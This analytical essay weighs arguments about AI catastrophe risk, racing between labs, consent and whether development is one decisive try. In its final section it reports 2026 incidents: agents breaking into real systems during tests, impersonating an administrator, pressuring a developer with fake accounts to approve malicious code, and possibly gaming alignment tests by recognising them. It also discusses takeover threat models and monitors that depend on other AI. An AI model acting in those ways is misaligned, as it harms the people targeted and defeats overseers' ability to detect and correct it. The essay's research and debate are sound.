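Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety work can be harmful, not just helpful or useless. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk won't save her but will help her climb higher, so she will be hurt more badly when she falls.

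Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which four premises lead to the conclusion that people shouldn't work on AI safety. The first premise is that a safety failure is certain to happen at some point. The second is that the more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result. The third is that safety measures raise the level of power AI can be expected to reach before that first failure. The fourth is that people shouldn't do something they expect to make things worse. Since the conclusion seems implausible, Cappelen and colleagues ask which premise to give up.

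To see how the effect can arise, suppose AI passes through ten levels, and a failure does 2 units of damage at the first level, 4 at the second, and so on up to 1,024 at the tenth. The first failure ends development, and AI that passes all ten levels is safe.

| Chance of failure at each level | Chance of passing all ten | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30% | 3% | 42 |
| 10% | 35% | 89 |
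| 1% | 90% | 19 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 9.8 |

Reducing the chance of failure from 50 to 10 percent makes the expected damage nearly nine times as large. Safety measures are better than doing nothing only when they bring the chance of failure down to about 0.5 percent per level. So the argument can hold even when failure isn't certain, and it counts much more strongly against mediocre safety measures than against excellent ones.

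Cappelen and colleagues consider the optimistic reply that failure isn't certain, because safety could improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt this, since safety depends on fallible programmers and regulators, and near-perfect reliability is much harder to achieve than destruction. They compare staying safe to hitting an ever smaller bullseye. They add that even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead, and a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI is powerful enough. This is a good objection if AI keeps getting more dangerous forever. But if the danger eventually ends, as Gan assumes, a small risk for a limited time doesn't make failure certain.

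The second reply is to soften the fall. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures of this kind, such as antiviral drugs against an AI-designed virus, but think these measures face the same limits and may encourage people to build stronger systems. They concede more when they imagine handles fixed to the rock, which make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she does. The handles could therefore be a good idea even though she climbs higher.

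Defenders of safety work can also look beyond the first failure. The good AI does before it fails may make up for the disaster, though Cappelen and colleagues consider this too speculative to rely on. People may also learn more from a serious accident than from a mild one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too.

The hardest case the paper raises for its own argument involves a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, when only the village can be saved. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but is plainly right. The paper answers that nobody can be so certain about later AI disasters, and that a small disaster might prevent a larger one. It admits that the overall effect is complicated.

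The village example shows that the most important assumption in the calculation above is that a failure ends development. An early failure is useful there only for that reason. If people instead carry on after every failure, the damage adds up over all ten levels. The expected total is then 1,023 at a 50 percent chance of failure per level, 205 at 10 percent and 20 at 1 percent, so every improvement in safety helps.

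The attack by OpenAI's agents was closer to this second case, since companies kept building stronger models afterwards. But it did lead Amodei to call for a slower pace, so small failures can make people more careful without stopping them. Safety work that prevents such failures also removes some useful warnings, even when the work is worth doing.

Cappelen and colleagues also note that once a climber is above a fatal height, going higher doesn't make a fall any worse. Gan's scenario starts above that height, because a loss of control at any stage counts as total and irreversible. For such risks, a later failure is no worse than an earlier one, so chalk is worth having if it gives the climber even a modest chance of reaching the top.

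## What can one player's refusal achieve when many are playing?

A person playing Russian roulette can end the game by putting down the revolver, but if one company stops building AI, its rivals can carry on. The advice "don't play" could therefore answer any of three questions: whether anyone should build AI, whether a particular company should build it if others will anyway, and whether a company may expose people to a risk they never agreed to. Someone could consistently believe that nobody should build AI, that a careful company does some good by taking part, and that this company still needs the public's permission.

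### One withdrawal

Suppose five equal companies share a cumulative hazard of 0.20, or 0.04 each. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.20), or 18.1 percent. If one company leaves, the new probability depends on how much of its work the others take up.

| Share of its work that rivals take up | Cumulative hazard | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 14.8% |
| Half | 0.18 | 16.5% |
| All | 0.20 | 18.1% |

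Leaving can even raise the risk. Suppose the most careful company contributes only 0.02 and the other four contribute 0.045 each. If the others take over its work and do it no more carefully than their own, the total rises to 0.225 and the risk to 20.1 percent. Any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can give this as a reason to stay, but if several think so, some of them are wrong.

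When a company leaves, its rivals are likely to fill the gap if they were short of something it gives up, such as customers, engineers or chips. They are less likely to if they were already going as fast as they could, or if the company had skills that nobody else has. A single employee is usually easy to replace. The Manhattan Project finished the bomb without the physicist Joseph Rotblat. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts that he left after concluding that he had overestimated the German nuclear threat.

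How much each company adds to the risk may also depend on its position in the race. If the danger comes only from the most advanced system, a company in fourth place removes no risk by leaving, while the leader's exit delays the danger by about the length of its lead.

The usual argument for carrying on, that if we don't build it, they will, as the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* puts it, treats rivals' plans as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, holding back may make them less likely to race. A company that leaves may also persuade others that the danger is real, or make an agreement easier to reach. Suppose rivals take up all its work, but its departure creates a 10 percent chance of an agreement that halves the total hazard. The average risk then falls from 18.1 to about 17.3 percent, roughly a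 quarter of the reduction if the company left and nobody replaced it.

### When one actor is enough

One person acting alone can cause some harms, for example by publishing the recipe for a deadly virus. Suppose ten actors can each start a harmful project, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one starts it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises even if all ten want what is best for everyone, because the project goes ahead if even the most optimistic of them judges it safe.

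In one model, each actor estimates a project's value with an independent random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single actor goes ahead 16 percent of the time, but at least one of five does so 58 percent of the time. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who expected a few rabbits to do little harm.

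The remedies they propose have different weaknesses:

- The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But they may not know who the others are, the information may itself be the danger, and they may still disagree afterwards.
- Each actor can set a higher bar by asking how good the project would look if everybody else had decided against it. In one of their examples, an actor should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two actors, and above 1 when there are four. People rarely know enough about the other actors, or about their own errors, to calculate this.
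- The actors can defer to a law, a custom or a vote, even if they privately disagree. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the following February had agreed on guidelines. National laws, however, leave the same problem between countries, where the most permissive government decides.

If the ten actors hold a majority vote, at least six must be wrong for a harmful project to pass, which happens about once in 7,000 votes, assuming their errors are independent. If all ten rely on the same flawed safety test, they are all wrong 10 percent of the time, and voting doesn't help.

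The opposite problem arises when everyone must agree, because one player's mistake can then block a good action. If ten governments must all ratify a good treaty, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the treaty fails 65 percent of the time. Requiring unanimity is therefore a poor general remedy.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Many advances came from people who ignored their peers, and Daniel Ellsberg probably wouldn't have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to others with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The record is also incomplete for catastrophic risks, because only survivors can look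 back.

### Racing for a prize

These remedies are for people who want the best for everyone, but companies also want to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each rival, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

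Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. The cost is a disaster probability higher by ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at

s = μ/(en),

which gives a disaster probability of 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The next table uses their formulas with μ set to 2, so that differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

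| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows its own | If everybody knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous, and here so do more teams. More surprisingly, so does more information, because a team that knows it is weak gives up safety to catch up, and a leader who sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead. The model leaves little room for restraint, though, because each team chooses once and can't respond to what the others do, and at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

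*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of tasks. When the same total resources are split among more companies, more goes into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. If the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would harm companies whether or not they had taken part in the race, so they may as well try to win.

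The five equal companies show how this can happen. Suppose the winner gains 10 and a catastrophe costs each company 100. If all five race and have equal chances of winning, each can expect 0.819 × 10/5 − 0.181 × 100 = −16.5. They would all be better off if nobody raced. But if one company leaves and its rivals take up all its work, it can expect −18.1, so it should stay. If they took up none of its work, it could expect −14.8 and should leave. Staying and leaving are about equally good for the company when rivals take up half its work.

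Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources for each company make AGI safer if there are few companies and more dangerous if there are many. If one company can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too. A cautious public project can have a similar effect.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one company's restraint could achieve. The model uses the same scenario as Gan's work on a single developer, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk. Three labs now choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. When one lab slows down, it removes only a third of the hazard that all three could remove by slowing down together, and it may also lose the prize for commercial leadership. With N labs, each accepts another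 month of delay only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much each month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In the scenario, the required reduction is 0.083. If a rule slows every lab equally, none falls behind, so a reduction equal to r, or 0.0025, is enough.

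| What the labs do | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three race | 75% |
| One almost stops capability research, and the others respond | 57% |
| All follow the best common rule that allows at most a year's delay | 47% |
| All choose separately, but arriving first doesn't help them win the prize | 12% |
| All follow the best common rule with no limit on delay | 6% |

When one lab almost stops, its rivals reduce the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent. Without that response, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent, so most of the reduction comes directly from the lab's own restraint. The total reduction, including the rivals' response, is 27 percent of what the unlimited common rule would achieve. A little restraint can make rivals speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what labs keep if they lose.

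Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but no limit on speed. In the model, audits can lower the risk by increasing safety work, but they don't reduce what each lab gains from going faster. If all three labs increased the share of compute for safety from 5 to 25 percent and kept racing, the risk would still be 54 percent.

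Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research and then chooses the κ that produces this result, so these numbers don't show that competition for a prize is why real labs move fast. The unlimited common rule lengthens development to 69 months, which would be hard to maintain if a developer outside the rule could catch up in a year. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the unlimited rule lowers it to about 4 percent.

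### When fear of catastrophe keeps rivals in check

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, ask when firms with such preferences would stop.

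Suppose two firms share a market worth 100. If both stop or both continue, each gets 50. If only one continues, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If at least one continues, both lose everything with probability p. A firm whose rival has stopped gets 50 by stopping and 80 × (1 − p) on average by continuing, so it should stop if p is above 37.5 percent. A firm whose rival continues should continue whatever p is, because stopping alone doesn't lower the risk.

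Below 37.5 percent, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by continuing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Above 37.5 percent, each firm wants to stop if the other does, so their problem is to coordinate and trust each other.

Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms can immediately see each other stop, know that both are rational, and cannot restart, they stop once the danger is high enough, because each knows that its rival will then stop too. If they are slow to detect a stop, they may instead race until disaster strikes. They may also do so if each suspects that the other will never stop, and when there is too little trust, disaster is the only possible outcome. A large enough improvement in detection speed helps, but a modest one can make things worse because each firm may be tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

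*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can slow down, pause and restart. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm stays within the safe level. Beyond that level the risk is constant or growing, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm's progress at top speed raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

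If both firms slow to the speed of safety, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A leader that slows down while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α. These amounts determine which plans the firms can sustain, that is, which plans neither firm would gain by changing alone. Suppose α is 60 percent a year, β is 40 percent, g is one half and the hazard beyond the safe level is constant.

| Hazard beyond the safe level | What the firms can sustain |
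|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Racing, but not permanently keeping pace with safety |
| 10 to 30% a year | Either one |
| Above 30% a year | Keeping pace with safety, but not racing in all circumstances |

If safety advanced at 80 percent of the firms' top speed, the limits would fall to 4 and 12 percent, because the firms would give up less by slowing down. In the middle range, the firms can stay at a safe pace if each would race forever once the other exceeded it. But they can also get stuck in a race that both would rather avoid and that neither can end just by slowing down. Even at high hazards, a firm far beyond the safe level may prefer to keep going, because safety would take too long to catch up.

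Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If rivals see a firm's progress only when it releases a product, the firm can race in secret and build a lead before they respond. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 30 percent a year, the firms can keep to a safe pace at a hazard of 11 percent only if this delay is at most about three months. At a hazard of 12 percent, the delay can be as long as about six months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to shorten it.

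Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race more dangerous, but in their model each team chooses only once, after learning about the others' strength. Information is more useful when firms can see whether rivals are keeping to a safe pace and respond if they aren't.

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches a gloomier conclusion about the race between the United States and China. In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe doesn't deter the two sides, and it widens the range of conditions in which they go ahead even though the expected result is bad for society. This makes sense if each side expects the other to go ahead anyway. Each then faces the catastrophe whatever it does, so only the prize affects its choice.

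The prospect of a shared catastrophe deters a company if its own restraint would noticeably lower the risk, either directly or by leading rivals to hold back. Its restraint is most likely to do this when there are few rivals, companies can quickly see each other's progress, coming second is tolerable, and safety improves while they wait. If rivals would take its place, a company has little selfish reason to stop, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

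### Who gave permission?

Stuart Russell's complaint that companies are playing roulette with the whole human race is partly about the odds and partly about permission. Playing Russian roulette alone is reckless, but pointing the revolver at a stranger is wrong even if it has a thousand chambers and the stranger would win money by surviving. Knowing the odds therefore isn't enough to tell whether a risk is permissible.

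But a rule against every risk without consent would forbid driving, since pedestrians never agree to it. Sven Ove Hansson, who devised the example of the dying lake, starts from a right not to be endangered by other people. He allows exceptions when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Drivers endanger one another, but they all get to travel. This test is stricter than comparing total benefits with total harms. If a project gives each of a thousand people a benefit of 10 and leaves one other person with an expected loss of 100, total benefits far exceed total harms, but the project fails Hansson's test unless that person gains in some other way. A developer of dangerous AI would have to show that people who own no shares and may never use its products still gain more than they risk.

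Defenders of a technology can reply that blocking its benefits also imposes on people without their consent. Someone dying of a disease that AI might cure never agreed to a delay, and hungry people never agreed to a ban on better crops. This is a strong objection to requiring everyone's consent. If only one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 refusals worldwide. But like Bostrom's point about the old and the sick, the objection doesn't justify letting companies decide for everyone. Many people also think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, although a government that bans a cure does more than fail to help.

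A vote could take both claims into account, but someone has to decide who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors who could start a project, two of whom favour it, while almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful. They suggest that a vote among everyone affected might be morally preferable. A vote among only the actors able to start the project could also be biased, because it leaves out those who thought it was a bad idea and so never developed the ability. A vote among leading AI developers would likewise exclude everyone who had refused to become one, and no vote can include people who aren't born yet.

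The question of permission also limits the argument that somebody else will build it anyway. A company whose rivals would fully replace it makes nobody safer by leaving, but it does stop exposing people to danger itself. The careful company in the earlier example has a better excuse for staying, since people face an 18.1 percent risk if it stays and a 20.1 percent risk if it leaves. If asked, they might well choose to have it stay. But this excuse depends on the company being right about how careful it is and what its rivals would do, and it has an interest in judging both in its own favor.

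## Is AI development one decisive throw or many smaller ones?

A company that stays in the race because it trusts itself to be careful is counting on a chance to find and correct its mistakes. Whether it gets that chance depends on what form the danger takes. Bostrom's models contain one moment of launch, while Gan's spread the danger over many months and several generations of AI. Some researchers think there may be no decisive moment, and that people could gradually lose control of their future.

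### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known case that AI development is one decisive throw in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They distinguish between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop its developers from changing it, and "after", when it could do both.

1. If AI keeps getting more capable, some system will be the first that could take over.
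2. Developers can test their safety methods only on weaker systems, because a failed test on one that could take over would be the catastrophe itself.
3. The stronger system will differ from the weaker ones in ways that matter, if only because it will have options that they lacked.
4. The methods therefore have to work the first time, in conditions nobody has tried.
5. Engineers seldom manage this even with machines they understand, and nobody understands modern AI well, because developers train it rather than design it piece by piece.

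Yudkowsky and Soares compare building superintelligence to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground but can't reach it for repairs after launch, and small errors have destroyed several. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international ban.

Anyone who thinks such a system is possible will find the first two steps hard to dispute. The size of the risk depends much more on the third. Suppose that methods which worked on the weaker systems have a 5 percent chance of failing on a system that resembles them, and a 90 percent chance of failing on one that differs in some important way. If an important difference is 10 percent likely, the risk is 13.5 percent. If it is 90 percent likely, the risk is 81.5 percent. Developers get only one critical try in both cases, so we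 can infer little about the odds from that fact alone.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already separated these points in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that developers must get alignment (making an AI's goals fit what people want) right on the first critical try, but denied that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine Asterisk in 2025, objected that it relies on a sudden leap in capability and does little to argue for one. The philosopher Will MacAskill similarly objected that if each system is only slightly stronger than the last, developers can study very similar systems and perhaps use them to help check it.

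Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a smooth rise in capability may still bring a sudden change in behaviour. A prisoner who gets a little stronger every day stays in his cell until the day he can bend the bars. So the third step could be true even if progress is gradual, but the example doesn't show that it is likely. The guards could measure the prisoner's grip, or put him in a cell with weak bars inside a second, stronger cell and see what he does. Developers can run similar tests by giving an AI fake chances to escape, though these only work if the AI can't tell that they are fake.

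### Learning from each release

OpenAI described the opposite view in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It used to think of artificial general intelligence as arriving in a single moment, but now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If there were a single moment, developers could only rehearse for it by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially held back its language model GPT-2. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI therefore favours "iterative deployment", in which it releases systems step by step, watches how people misuse them and gives society time to adapt.

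This kind of learning by doing needs more than a smooth rise in test scores. The next system's faults have to resemble this one's, failures have to come to light while people can still respond, and developers need enough time to fix the cause before they build something stronger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on the same kind of continuity when it uses experience with earlier models as one argument that the company's recent models have no severe hidden misalignment. But it also lists, among the limitations of its case, the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models get larger.

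In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely less on continuity between models. They distinguish what AI can do in a laboratory from how widely people use it. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners had to reorganise whole production lines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that an AI will have to prove reliable in less important decisions before anyone lets it make important ones, so even a sudden jump in capability would give it little power at first. They recommend resilience, such as stronger cyber defences, so that society can absorb unpredicted failures.

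Narayanan and Kapoor's view depends on its own premise, that AI gets power mainly from people who choose to hand it over. This seems right for hospitals and courts. It is less convincing for AI companies, which can use a new model to help build the next one as soon as it works, and for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that get into computers without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that such break-ins have so far done little damage.

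### Harm without a decisive moment

Yudkowsky and Soares picture the catastrophe as an event, and so does Ord, who wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts this "decisive" risk with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms such as propaganda, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs wear down the systems society depends on. Eventually a shock that society would once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

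*AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, gives the example of financial crises, which no single bank causes. After decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash, but a bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so its trouble didn't lead to stricter rules. The system seemed sound until it had become too fragile to withstand a shock.

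A record of survival is especially misleading when shocks become more likely to cause a collapse over time. Suppose a serious shock comes once a decade on average. At first only one shock in 1,000 would cause a collapse, but growing dependence on AI doubles that share every five years. The total risk of collapse is about 2 percent over the first 25 years and 31 percent over the first 45. Shocks never become more frequent, and society will probably recover from the first two or three, so anyone who only counted recoveries would see no warning.

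*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a process of human disempowerment that may not need a final shock. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI does most of the work, most of that income stops going to workers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits then has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies that insist on human decision-makers lose to competitors that don't.

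The changes also reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay comfortable for a long time while losing their influence. At worst, people could no longer afford land and energy that AI systems put to more profitable use. The loss would be permanent, and it could happen without any AI trying to seize power.

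AI replaces people through many separate decisions, so there is no single throw to refuse. One firm's choice about whether to replace an accountant with an AI has almost no effect on the overall danger. Vredenburgh applies Thoma's argument about precaution over time to this problem. Under a precautionary principle, each use of AI would probably be acceptable separately, but all of them together would call for caution. People would have to refuse a whole pattern of use, perhaps by limiting how far AI can replace officials and judges, and enforce the limit in many cases that looked harmless.

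A slow danger usually leaves time to respond. But people would respond to this one by voting, striking, boycotting and taxing, and the process weakens these powers. If they wait for clear evidence that they have lost influence, they may have too little left to regain it.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen but don't estimate how likely it is. The most doubtful step in their account is that people who still control governments and armies would fail to act while they could. Kulveit and colleagues answer that pressure from one part of society would undermine resistance in the others, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Vredenburgh suggests testing how well social systems would withstand shocks, as central banks have done with commercial banks since the financial crisis. Such tests would give people a reason to act before a collapse, but the methods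 for running them don't exist yet.

### Several protections in a row

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the danger from the other side and ask what could save humanity. (Cappelen and Hawthorne also helped write the paper about the climber who asks for chalk.) They think we survive if at least one of four protections holds:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
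- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any system that does have destructive goals.

Cappelen and colleagues call the last two alignment and oversight. A catastrophe requires all four protections to fail, so its probability is

P(no barrier) × P(no ban, given no barrier) × P(alignment fails, given neither) × P(oversight fails, given that the other three have failed).

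If each of the four protections has a 50 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25 percent. It rises to 66 percent if each has a 10 percent chance, and falls to one in 10,000 if each has a 90 percent chance. Cappelen and colleagues consider the last figure far too optimistic and put the risk at 5 percent or more. Their estimate covers the next few thousand years and includes near-extinction and a lasting loss of human autonomy as well as extinction, so it isn't the chance of losing one decisive throw.

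Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but objects to putting 50 percent in every place. Much of our oversight of powerful AI will probably rely on other AI, which won't help if alignment has failed. Suppose oversight has a 50 percent chance of working in general, and half of that chance comes from methods that need aligned AI. Once alignment has failed, oversight has only a 25 percent chance of working, and the total risk rises from 6.25 to 9.4 percent. If a third of the chance depends on aligned AI and another third on a successful ban, the risk is 10.4 percent. These shares are arbitrary, as Grossi partly concedes by calling the principle behind them controversial. But the dependence is real. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is now typical to use one advanced AI agent to monitor another. (AISI is the AI Security Institute,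 a British government research body.)

Grossi adds that a protection can do harm when it fails. If people try to ban AI research and someone builds powerful AI anyway, the methods for controlling it may be outdated because research on them dwindled too.

The estimate could also be too high. Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, points out that Cappelen and colleagues may have overlooked ways to survive. For example, many rival AI systems might keep one another in check even though none is aligned or overseen by people. Dung therefore treats the calculation as an upper limit on the risk. That is right only if the figures for the four protections aren't too optimistic, and Grossi argues that they are.

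The effect of dependence is easier to see when all the protections are alike. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail once in 10 billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail 10 percent of the time, and nine of them add no protection. The next table adds two cases in between, in which a single cause sometimes defeats every technique, but each technique still fails 10 percent of the time overall.

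| Chance that one cause defeats every technique | All fail, with 1 technique | With 3 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (independent) | 10% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 10% | 1.07% | 1.00% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% (perfectly correlated) | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even a 1 percent chance of a shared failure makes three techniques about ten times more likely to all fail than if they were independent, and adding seven more hardly helps. Testing the techniques one at a time wouldn't show a developer which row is true, because each technique fails 10 percent of the time in every row.

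Dung and Mai compare seven real alignment techniques and tentatively conclude that they share many of the conditions under which they could fail. Two such conditions are developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety, such as accepting a less capable system, and extreme or sudden growth in capability. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect claim that the move from "before" to "after" is another shared condition, one that would make nearly every technique fail at once. If they are right, even a long list of safeguards offers little protection, but otherwise a few fairly unreliable safeguards could make the decisive throw quite safe.

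### What 2026 has shown about finding and fixing errors

AI agents misbehaved often enough in 2026 to show how well developers find and correct mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet.

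Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, which dated from January, and found it only in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. So detection worked, but in one case it took about seven months and happened partly because of an outsider's request. Anthropic saw no attempt at concealment in the four cases, so they leave open whether the same search would find a system that hid what it was doing. Using Claude to review Claude's transcripts is also the kind of dependent protection that worries Grossi.

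*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. Some of them posed as an administrator by replacing one letter of the name with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it told the public. A developer can fix a fault without disclosing it, but then other developers can't learn from it, and the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend depends on their learning.

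AISI's experience is the most encouraging because the institute corrected its mistake fairly quickly. In August it reported that agents in one of its tests had taken sustained action against real people. In the worst case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a software developer to approve malicious code. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By the start of October it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

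It is less clear whether anyone has corrected the models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested, in which case the improvement might vanish outside the test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training after the incidents. Cotra also warns that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to seize control, and that training may only teach models to do well on alignment tests.

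People were able to investigate and respond after all these failures. Advocates of iterative deployment would expect such a record, but so would Yudkowsky and Soares, because every incident happened on the "before" side of their line. So although the incidents are good evidence about how people handle small failures, they are weak evidence about the first one that could be fatal.

In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic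 could have vetoed it but removed nothing, so it at least shows that outsiders can criticise a company's safety case in public. If limited capability is what keeps the risk low, that protection will weaken as the models improve, and the review can't show whether the other protections will be good enough by then.

The models are improving quickly. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. It doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, it nearly quadrupled during the seven months Anthropic took to find the January incident. By the time a correction that slow is ready, developers may have already replaced the model it was designed for with a much stronger one.

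Progress is uneven, however. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Kapoor was not surprised that models do worse on open-ended tasks. This supports the idea that AI will be slow to take over work that needs judgement. Much safety research also needs judgement, so the result weakens the hope that AI will soon do most of that research.

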